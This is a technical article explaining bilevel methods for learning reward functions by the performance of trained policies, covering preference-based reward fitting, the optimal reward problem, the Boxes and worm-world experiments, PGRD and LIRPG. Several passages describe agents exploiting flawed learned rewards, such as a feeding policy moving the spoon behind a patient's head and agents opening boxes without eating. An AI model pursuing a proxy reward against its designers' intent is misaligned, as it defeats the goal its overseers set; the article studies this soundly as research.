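# Learning reward functions by how well the policies trained on them perform: bilevel methods and the signal they depend on

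## Rewards, policies and optimization at two levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. The reward function assigns these rewards and so defines the task. Engineers usually write it by hand or fit it to human judgements, then keep it fixed while they train the agent. In a smaller line of research, researchers adjust the reward function itself. They train an agent on a candidate reward, measure how well the agent does, change the reward accordingly, and repeat. Researchers posed this as the "optimal reward problem" in 2010, and by 2026 others had applied the idea to language models. These methods are called bilevel because optimizing the reward includes optimizing the agent.

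### Reward, return and policy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define it, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. At step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, lands in state sₜ₊₁ and receives R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The return of an episode is the discounted sum:

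return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network with parameters θ, and training adjusts θ to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods run the policy and then shift θ so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more probable.

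All of this assumes that the reward function R is already given. In a video game, the score can often serve as R. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of robot tasks for which it is unclear how to write a reward function. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted.

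### Fitting a reward to preferences

An alternative is to learn the reward function from human comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to these preference labels, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on it. With 700 labels, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks nearly matched agents that had the true reward. With 900 labels, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a reward function.

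To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the assumption that every item has some hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and taking a clip's score to be the sum of the learned rewards along it, gives

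P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same logic. Fitting the reward means minimizing the sum, over all labels, of −log P(the choice the person made), which raises the total rewards of preferred clips relative to rejected ones. For clips of equal length, a constant added to every reward cancels out of the formula, so the labels don't determine where zero lies. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have mean zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them. For language models, the same formula compares two answers to the same prompt.

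In strict two-stage reward learning, the reward function is fitted before policy training begins, and policy training does not change it. Christiano and colleagues ran the two processes side by side, so people kept labeling clips of the current policy's behavior. When the researchers instead collected all labels at the start, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley over and over. Fresh labels help with this problem, but the fitting criterion is still agreement with the labels and does not measure how well the resulting policy performs.

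### Why a good fit can train a poor policy

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how far apart the two can be. In three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, they generated 52,326 preference labels from that reward, fitted a neural network to the labels, and trained policies on the learned reward. For comparison, they also trained policies on the true reward.

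| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the failed policy earned more of the learned reward than the good policy did, so poor policy training was not the cause. In the feeding task, nearly all the example behavior approached the patient's mouth from the front, where the signed and absolute distances from spoon to mouth agree, and the network learned the signed one. A policy that maximizes the resulting reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The labeled data contained hardly any such behavior, so the mistake barely reduced the reward's accuracy. Tien and colleagues chose tasks that show the problem, so their percentages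 don't indicate how common it is. But across their experiments, validation error was only weakly related to how well the policy did, and a more accurate reward sometimes trained a worse policy.

An error in the reward matters only where it changes behavior. Gleave and colleagues list changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies unchanged in any environment. One can multiply all rewards by a positive number, add a constant (if γ is below 1 and episodes never end), or add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. Rewards that look very different can therefore train the same behavior.

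By contrast, a small error in a reward can ruin the policy trained on it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than at the goal. Measured along an expert's paths, it was practically indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet policies trained on Mirage averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. An accuracy score averages over the data, so an error in one state may barely change it, but a policy optimizer searches for the highest value it can reach, so that same error can draw the policy away from the goal.

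Two-stage learning can still work. In the same maze, a reward that Gleave and colleagues fitted to preferences trained policies with a return of −5.6, close to expert level. On the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a reward learned from 1,400 labels trained slightly better policies than the true reward did, perhaps because it gave earlier credit for behavior that tends to lead to success. But how well a reward fits the data is not enough to show whether it will train good policies. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) calls this problem "objective mismatch" in language models. Developers assume that higher reward-model scores for the current policy go with better results in later evaluation, but nobody has proved that they do.

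Operations researchers met the same problem with forecasts. A delivery company predicts travel times, a solver turns them into routes, and the standard practice was to judge the predictions by their accuracy. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed judging them by the resulting decision, measured as the true cost of the route picked from the forecast minus the cost of the best route. In their smallest example, the costs of two roads depend on a single variable x, and there are 20 data points. Straight lines fitted by least squares follow the costs closely but cross at the wrong x, so the driver takes the wrong road over a whole range of conditions. Lines fitted to the decision cost look nothing like the data but make no wrong choice on it, because they only need to cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, cautions that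 the gain comes when the model cannot represent the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. When the model can represent it, plain prediction learns faster from the same data, since judging by decisions discards much of the information in each observation.

### The bilevel problem

The same change of yardstick can be made for rewards. Write the learned reward as r_φ, with adjustable parameters φ, and let π(φ) be the policy that comes out of training on it. The problem then has two levels:

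upper level: choose φ to maximize F(π(φ))

lower level: π(φ) = the policy with the highest expected return under r_φ

The outer signal, F, measures how good the trained policy is, and it can be almost anything computable. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), F is the policy's performance on validation levels it did not train on. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the trained model gives to real data. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the fit to preference labels on clips that the trained policy itself produces. F still stands in for what the designers want, and may turn out to be another imperfect proxy.

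Benechehab and colleagues trace bilevel problems to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work in economics, where a leader moves first and must anticipate a follower's best response. In reward learning, the reward is the leader's move and the trained policy is the follower's response.

If r_φ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the value of F(π(φ)) depends on which one the lower level returns. Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same difficulty in their setting, where a forecast of zero cost everywhere gets a perfect score if the solver may break ties favorably. A common fix is to add an entropy bonus to the lower level. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions, and a weight called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows that under standard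 conditions the best policy is then unique. As the temperature falls to zero, this policy approaches the most random of the policies that are optimal for the reward alone. At any fixed temperature, however, the solution can be a poor one for the original problem.

Gleave and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging a reward by the policy it trains. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the agent goes there and the test misses the error. If A is blocked, it goes to C, the worst of the three. The test can also reject a correct reward because policy training failed. Someone who wants a good policy in a known setting can accept a wrong ranking of B and C, and has no use for a correct reward from which the learner cannot learn. The objection is more serious if the reward will be reused in a new environment.

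### Three ways to solve it

Improving φ by gradient ascent requires the hypergradient, the derivative of F with respect to φ. By the chain rule, it is the product of the derivative of F with respect to the policy parameters θ and the derivative of the trained θ with respect to φ. Standard methods give the first factor, but the second is hard to compute because θ is the result of a whole training run. Benechehab and colleagues sort the available solvers into three families.

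Each policy update is a formula that contains φ, so automatic differentiation can follow the effect of φ through one or more successive updates. This is called unrolling, and in reinforcement learning the resulting derivative is usually called a meta-gradient. It measures how φ affects the policy after K steps, not at the optimum. The standard way to compute it works backward from the last step and has to keep every intermediate state of the training run in memory. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, show that as the number of steps increases, the error of the derivative can grow for some time before it shrinks, even while the solution itself gets steadily closer to the optimum. Leaving the early steps out of the differentiation reduces both the error and the memory needed, and starting each inner run from the previous solution has a similar effect.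 Their proofs assume that the inner process contracts steadily toward a single solution, which policy training generally does not do.

Implicit differentiation uses the fact that, at the optimum, the gradient of the lower-level objective with respect to θ is zero. If φ changes a little, θ has to change so that the gradient stays zero, and that condition alone determines dθ/dφ. The method therefore doesn't need to store the history of the training run, which removes the memory problem. It does need to solve a linear system involving the policy Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return, which takes a lot of computation to estimate from sampled behavior. The policy also has to have converged, or nearly so. Benechehab and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data for which they had worked out the best reward parameter by hand, and 100 outer iterations of 50 inner steps each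 brought the parameter close to that value. Zeng and colleagues avoid second derivatives by letting the policy fall short of the lower-level optimum and adding a penalty for the shortfall to the upper-level objective, with a weight that increases over time.

**Scoring candidate rewards as black boxes.** An evolutionary algorithm or another search method can optimize the reward without computing a derivative. Each round trains a policy on each of several candidate rewards, computes F for each policy, and uses the results to propose the next batch. This works with any learner and any F, including ones with no derivative. However, every candidate requires a training run, and the number of candidates needed grows quickly with the number of reward parameters.

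### An example with two actions

A small example shows how the learned reward, the policy and the outer signal relate. An agent chooses once between actions A and B, whose true values are 1 and 0. The learned reward assigns them r_A and r_B, but only the gap D = r_A − r_B will matter, and it starts at 0. The policy has a single parameter z, the logit gap, and chooses A with the softmax probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The outer signal F is the expected true value, which here equals p.

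With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, the lower level maximizes

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p)(D − z), which is zero only when z = D, so at convergence the policy's logit gap equals the reward gap. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) uses the same kind of lower level, whose solution is a softmax policy, also called a Boltzmann policy. Without the bonus, the best policy would jump from B to A as D passed zero, and the hypergradient would be zero everywhere except at the jump, where it would not exist.

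We can now find the hypergradient by implicit differentiation. Since z = D, a small increase in D raises z by the same amount. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at the start, so the hypergradient is also 0.25. Because it is positive, the outer loop raises the reward of A relative to B.

One learning step of size 1 from the uniform policy, z = 0, moves z to 0.25D. Differentiating through this step gives a meta-gradient of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, because a small increase in D raises z by only a quarter as much. The direction is right, but the size is a quarter of the converged value. After K steps, the meta-gradient is 0.25 × (1 − 0.75ᴷ), or about 0.11 for two steps and 0.24 for ten. The curse of unrolling does not appear, because the uniform policy is already optimal at D = 0. The short-run value also depends on details that do not affect the converged one.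 Halving the step size halves the one-step value. Giving each action its own logit, as Zeng and colleagues do, makes one step move the gap twice as far, for a meta-gradient of 0.125.

A black-box search would train one policy at D = 0.1 and another at D = −0.1, and find F = 0.525 and F = 0.475. If F is known precisely, the slope between them is 0.2498, which is nearly exact. But if the experimenter estimates each F from 100 trials, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the difference between the two values of F.

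Adding the same constant to r_A and r_B leaves D, the policy and F unchanged. The hypergradient is 0.25 with respect to r_A and −0.25 with respect to r_B, so F has zero slope in the direction that raises both equally. Performance therefore cannot determine the rewards' zero point, and neither can preference labels.

The outer loop does not recover the true gap either. Suppose a judge whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true values labels many pairs. The judge picks A 73% of the time, the fitted reward has D = 1, and the policy trained on it also picks A 73% of the time. Fitting would stop there, but the hypergradient at D = 1 is still about 0.20, and it stays positive however large D becomes. At D = 5 the policy picks A 99.3% of the time. The outer loop keeps exaggerating the difference between the actions because the entropy bonus pulls the policy back toward an even split,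 and it can offset that pull only by distorting the reward.

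## The 2010 search for the best reward in a simulated world

In the two-action example, the outer loop distorted the reward because the entropy bonus handicapped the agent by pulling it toward random choice. The researchers who first posed the optimal reward problem found the same effect in simulated animals. A learner with limits often does better when trained on a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

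### The optimal reward problem

Their question came from psychology. Monkeys will work for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other prize, and psychologists call this intrinsic motivation. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked how such activities could have become rewarding. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but an animal learns from what feels good or bad to it. We can therefore treat evolution as an outer loop that tries out reward functions, and each animal's life as an inner loop in which it learns behavior from one of them.

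The definition starts from a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a distribution over environments and a fitness function F. The agent lives one lifetime in a randomly drawn environment, learning from reward r, and this produces a history h of everything it observed and did. F assigns that history a number. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)], where h is the agent's lifetime when it learns from r in a random environment

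Here the outer signal F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including early mistakes, whereas the bilevel problem as written earlier scores only the policy that training produces. A reward can therefore score highest under F because the agent learns quickly from it, even if another reward would eventually lead to a better policy.

The obvious candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards each gain in fitness as it occurs, so that the rewards over a lifetime add up to F(h). If fitness is the number of offspring, this reward is 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. If the candidates include this reward, the optimal reward must have at least as high an expected fitness, since it is the best of the candidates, but it may not do strictly better. The guarantee also applies only to true expected fitness, which an experimenter has to estimate by averaging over simulated lifetimes. When thousands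 of these noisy averages are compared, the highest is ahead partly by luck.

*MLREF* (2026) and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) still use a narrower version of the definition for reward functions that language models write. Both look for the reward with the highest fitness, but their fitness function scores the trained agent rather than its whole lifetime, and their definitions do not average over a distribution of environments.

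### The Boxes experiment

Singh, Lewis and colleagues published the main experiment in full in 2010, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a world called Boxes, a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms, with gaps to pass through. Two of the four corners hold a box each, which allows six layouts, and the boxes stay in place for the agent's whole life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat.

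When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and fully open after that. Every closed box contains food, but the food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat during the half-open step. An open box closes with probability 0.1 per step, so it stays open for ten steps on average. Walking from one box to the other takes fewer than ten steps, so an agent that goes back and forth can eat more than one that waits for the same box to close. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step, and the agent is hungry the rest of the time.

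The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates the discounted future reward for taking each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took toward the reward it received plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one.

A candidate reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's location. Only seven combinations of hunger and box states can occur. Guided by earlier trials, Singh and colleagues picked a few values between −1 and 1 for each combination and tested all 54,000 resulting reward functions. For each function, they averaged fitness over 200 random environments at several learning rates and exploration rates, and kept the best average. They ran the search under two conditions, one with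 lifetimes of 10,000 steps and food available throughout, the other with lifetimes of 20,000 steps and food only in the second half. The shorter condition alone takes 108 billion simulated steps for each setting of the learning parameters.

These are the winning rewards, next to the best fitness-based ones, which can distinguish only between satiated and hungry:

| Agent and boxes | Best reward, food throughout | Best fitness-based, food throughout | Best reward, late food | Best fitness-based, late food |
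|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

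Both of the best reward functions favor opening boxes. When food is available throughout, a hungry agent gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 if a box is half-open and a small negative reward in every other state. When food appears only late, the half-open states are worth −0.01, which is still 0.04 better than the alternatives. Both functions also give more reward for eating when the other box is open, as it often is if the agent has just come from there.

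The late-food condition shows why. Nothing the agent does in the first 10,000 steps can raise its fitness, so the fitness-based reward gives it no reason to prefer the boxes to any other spot. An agent rewarded for opening boxes learns during those steps where they are and how to move between them. Once the food arrives, it eats at a nearly constant rate, whereas the fitness-based agent speeds up only as it discovers that opening boxes leads to food. Agents trained on the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while those trained on the fitness-based reward mostly loitered near one box and waited for it to close.

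The small penalties for hunger also matter. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a world without episodes, but it can change how the agent learns. The table of estimates starts near zero. If every hungry step gives a reward of −0.01, the estimate for any action the agent tries soon drops below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. A reward of exactly 0 for hunger doesn't encourage the agent to explore in this way, which is probably why the best reward beat the best candidate with zero reward for hunger by a large margin.

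Agents trained on some candidate rewards kept both boxes open more often than agents trained on the winning one, but they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. Opening boxes is a proxy for eating, and agents rewarded too much for it pursue it instead of eating. The search could reject those candidates because its outer signal was the number of meals, which the simulator counts exactly. The Boxes experiment therefore tests reward search with a perfect outer signal, which few real tasks have.

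An experiment in the 2009 paper shows how narrow the useful range can be. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that agents drank far more and ate too little.

The second experiment of 2010 used an agent that plans with a learned model. Three dead-end corridors make up a 3 × 3 grid, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. Once the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see a worm only when standing on it. Its model leaves out the past, so it predicts a chance of food at a corridor end the agent has just found empty. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while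 an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward Singh and colleagues found had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An agent with this reward searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms.

### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attributed such gains to the agent's limits. An agent without limits could follow any rule for choosing actions from its past observations. Given the designer's own reward, it would follow the rule with the highest expected return by the designer's measure, so no other reward could lead to a better rule. It might still start out ignorant of its surroundings, but it would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. This was a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg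 (2011) derived it in *The Optimal Reward Problem* directly from the definition of an unlimited agent.

The argument implies that a special reward should stop helping once the agent's limits are gone. To test this, Sorg and colleagues made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan, from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so a better reward cannot help. At depth 8 or more it can always see a path to the worm, and the designer's reward produces optimal behavior. Between these depths, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

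They then let the agent plan without a depth limit and gave it other defects. The figures below are worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The researchers had selected the depth experiment's rewards in much shorter runs of 10,000 steps. The first row uses the same hidden worms and reward weights as the 2010 experiment.

| Defect | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Reference agent |
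|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of which corridors are empty | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Two dark cells look identical | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Model misses a link between wind and worm | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the reference agent keeps track of where the worm could be. In the other two rows, the reference agent is the best of those that avoid the troublesome cells.

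The dark cells lie on the short route to the food. Because the agent cannot tell them apart, its model predicts that stepping in on one side will sometimes lead out on the other, so it keeps entering and leaving on the same side. The best reward penalizes transitions that the model has recently predicted badly and adds a small bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, which leads the agent to take the long way around. In the windy world, a fan blows the agent away from the worm, and the same kind of reward again sends it around the obstacle. When the researchers swapped the two rewards, the agent using each one still performed nearly as well as the reference agent in the other world. This suggests that the rewards may be reusable, though the two worlds are small and much alike.

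The fifth test was Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was a Q-learner that approximated its table at various resolutions. Rewarding the agent for the height of the tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest.

Terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which leave the optimal policies unchanged, cannot provide all of these gains. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for a learner of this kind, adding such terms is equivalent to starting the table at different values, so their influence fades as the agent learns. An agent hunting hidden worms has to keep exploring for its whole life, which requires a reward that changes the agent's goal.

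In the most extreme example, from Sorg's thesis, the agent is limited by time. In a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another, a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1, but the agent can catch a fish only if it carries a worm there without eating it. In lifetimes of roughly 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward then strongly favors worms and strongly penalizes fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the signs flip, and the penalty on worms stops the agent from eating its bait. Agents with the designer's values, shifted by the best constant, did not switch to fishing until about 40,000 steps.

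So a reward found this way fits one agent with one lifespan. It would be a poor record of what the designer wants, and it may stop working if the learner changes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed by experiment that reward functions can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings, and found signs of the same problem when experts designed rewards by hand. The optimal reward problem also takes the designer's goal as given, since Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences and sets aside how to find out what those are.

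### PGRD: a gradient through the planner

Exhaustive search was feasible only because the worlds were tiny and the rewards had few parameters. Later evolutionary searches chose candidates more efficiently, but they also need many training runs. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, presents PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), which instead improves the reward during a single agent lifetime.

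A planning agent turns its reward into behavior by a fixed calculation. The reward parameters φ are therefore also parameters of the policy, and a standard policy gradient method can adjust them, with the designer's reward as the outer signal. The agent first scores each action a, given its current observation o, by planning d steps ahead. If T(o′ | o, a) is the model's probability that o′ comes next, the scores are

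Q₀(o, a) = r_φ(o, a)

Q_d(o, a) = r_φ(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b),

where the sum runs over all possible next observations o′. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(τQ_d), where a larger τ makes the choice less random.

PGRD next computes how φ affected that choice. In the experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the recency feature above, and φ is the list of weights. The derivative of r_φ with respect to a weight is therefore the value of that weight's feature. The derivative of Q_d follows the same recursion as Q_d and equals the expected discounted total of that feature along the agent's planned path. If this total is higher for the plan that starts with action A than for the other plans, increasing the feature's weight makes A more likely.

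The agent keeps a fading record z of these influences, and updates the weights by

z ← βz + (derivative of the log probability of the chosen action)

φ ← φ + α · (designer's reward) · z,

where β, below 1, sets how quickly the record fades and α is the step size. Weights that made recent actions more likely go up when those actions pay off for the designer.

In the earlier two-action example, take depth 0 and τ = 1. At D = 0 the agent picks A half the time. When it picks A, the designer's reward is 1 and the derivative of the log probability with respect to D is 1 − p = 0.5. When it picks B, the designer's reward is 0, so there is no update. The average update is therefore proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the exact hypergradient at convergence. PGRD gets this without an inner training run because the planner recalculates the policy from the current reward at every decision. It doesn't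 have to differentiate through a history of learning steps, as the later method LIRPG does, or solve a linear system. At depth 0 the learned reward is just a score for each action, and PGRD reduces to OLPOMDP, an existing policy gradient method.

With a fixed model, suitably shrinking step sizes and some technical conditions, the weights converge, usually to a local optimum. Sorg and colleagues also proved that the right reward can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. Let C(o, a) be any set of scores that would produce the desired behavior, and give every pair of observation and action its own reward:

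r(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b C(o′, b)

Planning without a depth limit then returns exactly the scores C, whatever T is. The subtracted term cancels the model's predictions, errors included.

The researchers tested PGRD on the worm world with some random movement added. When the worm was visible, food was never more than 6 steps away, so a planner of depth 6 had nothing to gain from adapting its reward. At every smaller depth, agents that adapted their reward did much better than agents that kept the designer's. With a separate reward for each pair of observation and action, agents at all depths approached the optimum within about 5,000 steps. With a few recency features instead, agents that planned 3 to 5 steps ahead approached it sooner, but agents that planned fewer steps ahead never did. The researchers chose α and β separately for each depth from a list of values, so the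 method still required some search outside the agent's lifetime.

In another test, the agents planned with a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. They still reached the optimum, but learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. When the worm was hidden, planning hurt agents that used the designer's reward but helped agents that adapted their reward. On Acrobot, planning 6 steps ahead with an adapted reward beat both an adapted reward without planning and the designer's reward.

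These comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find the reward. An agent could use that time to plan more deeply instead, and Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, compared the two options at equal processor time per decision. In a small foraging grid, learning the reward worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it was better to keep the designer's reward and plan further ahead, and at depth 11 such an agent acted optimally. They also tried the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on a standard board, too many for any planner to search fully. For the largest planner they tested, learning a reward with PGRD nearly doubled the time per move. Even so, a smaller planner with a learned reward did better against a fixed opponent than a larger one that took the same time and used only the designer's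 reward for winning.

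## Learning a bonus reward through the policy's own updates

PGRD works only for agents that plan. An agent whose policy is a neural network responds to a new reward only through further training. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, introduced LIRPG (learning intrinsic rewards for policy gradient), an algorithm that differentiates through the training update to improve such an agent's reward while the agent learns.

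LIRPG adds a learned bonus, the intrinsic reward, to the extrinsic reward that defines the task. The policy learns from a weighted sum of the two. The outer loop adjusts the bonus to raise the extrinsic return, which excludes the bonus.

### One episode, two updates

Each iteration starts with one episode under the current policy, which has weights θ. For step t, let G_ex(t) be the discounted sum of extrinsic rewards from that step on, and G_in(t) the same sum for the bonus r_φ. The first update is an ordinary policy gradient step on the combined reward:

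θ′ = θ + α Σₜ [G_ex(t) + λ G_in(t)] ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the step size and λ is the weight of the bonus. The last factor is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make action aₜ more likely.

The second update changes φ. The outer signal is J_ex(θ′), the expected extrinsic return of the updated policy, and φ affects it only through θ′. The chain rule therefore gives

∇φ J_ex(θ′) = ∇θ′ J_ex(θ′) · ∇φ θ′.

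The second factor measures how the new weights would have differed under a slightly different bonus. Most of the update formula drops out of it. LIRPG treats the old weights θ as fixed, the extrinsic returns come from the environment, and the log probabilities depend only on θ. Only G_in contains φ, which leaves

∇φ θ′ = αλ Σₜ [Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇φ r_φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)] ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

The first factor is a policy gradient for the extrinsic reward, taken at the new weights. Estimating it directly would require a second episode, played by the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues reuse the first episode instead and correct for the mismatch by importance sampling, which weights each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the action counts 1.2 times. The estimate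 becomes

∇θ′ J_ex(θ′) ≈ Σₜ G_ex(t) · ∇θ′ π_θ′(aₜ | sₜ) / π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

The correction accounts for the action at step t, but not for the different states the new policy would reach or the different actions it would take later, so the estimate is accurate only while the two policies are close.

Finally, φ moves by a step size β times the product of the two factors. The bonus for a step goes up if making that step's action, and the actions leading up to it, more likely would raise the extrinsic return.

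The earlier two-action example shows a side effect of reusing the episode. Suppose the agent starts with no bonus and an equal chance of picking each action, α, β and λ are all 1, and each action has its own bonus. If the agent picks A, it earns 1, the first update moves its logit gap from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises the bonus for A by 0.235. If it picks B, it earns 0 and nothing changes. On average, then, the bonus for A rises by 0.118 and the bonus for B stays the same. With an exact evaluation of the updated policy, the bonus for A would rise by 0.059 and the bonus for B would fall by 0.063. The gap between the bonuses grows at almost the same rate either way, but reusing the episode changes only the bonus for A, the action that earns a reward. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues also trained a network to predict the extrinsic return. Comparing returns with such predictions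 reduces this imbalance, because a return below the prediction can then lower a bonus.

### Results on games and simulated robots

The first tests used 15 Atari video games. The policy was trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy gradient method in which a second network predicts returns to make the updates less noisy. Like the policy, the reward network received the last four screen images, and it produced a bonus between −1 and 1 for each action. Each agent trained on each game in five separate runs of 50 million steps. One baseline was A2C without a bonus. Another received a constant "live bonus" at every step, which encourages the agent to stay alive.

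The extrinsic reward was the change in game score, clipped to between −1 and 1, so a gain of 10 points counted the same as a gain of 1,000. The outer signal was therefore a simplified proxy for the reported score.

The second set of tests used five robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine and another policy gradient method, PPO (proximal policy optimization). To make learning harder, the researchers gave the accumulated extrinsic reward only once every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The main results are for a delay of 20 steps, with ten runs of a million steps for each robot.

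| Tasks | Baseline | LIRPG better | LIRPG not better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Atari games | A2C, no bonus | 15 | 0 |
| 15 Atari games | A2C, live bonus | 13 | 2 (Space Invaders, Asterix) |
| 5 MuJoCo robots | PPO, no bonus | 4 | 1 (Ant, where it did worse) |
| 5 MuJoCo robots | PPO, live bonus | 4 | 1 (HalfCheetah, about equal) |

On Atari, the gains over plain A2C, normalized by human scores, ranged from 2% to 189%, with a median of 14%. The learned bonus for most actions varied considerably during play, so the reward network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions.

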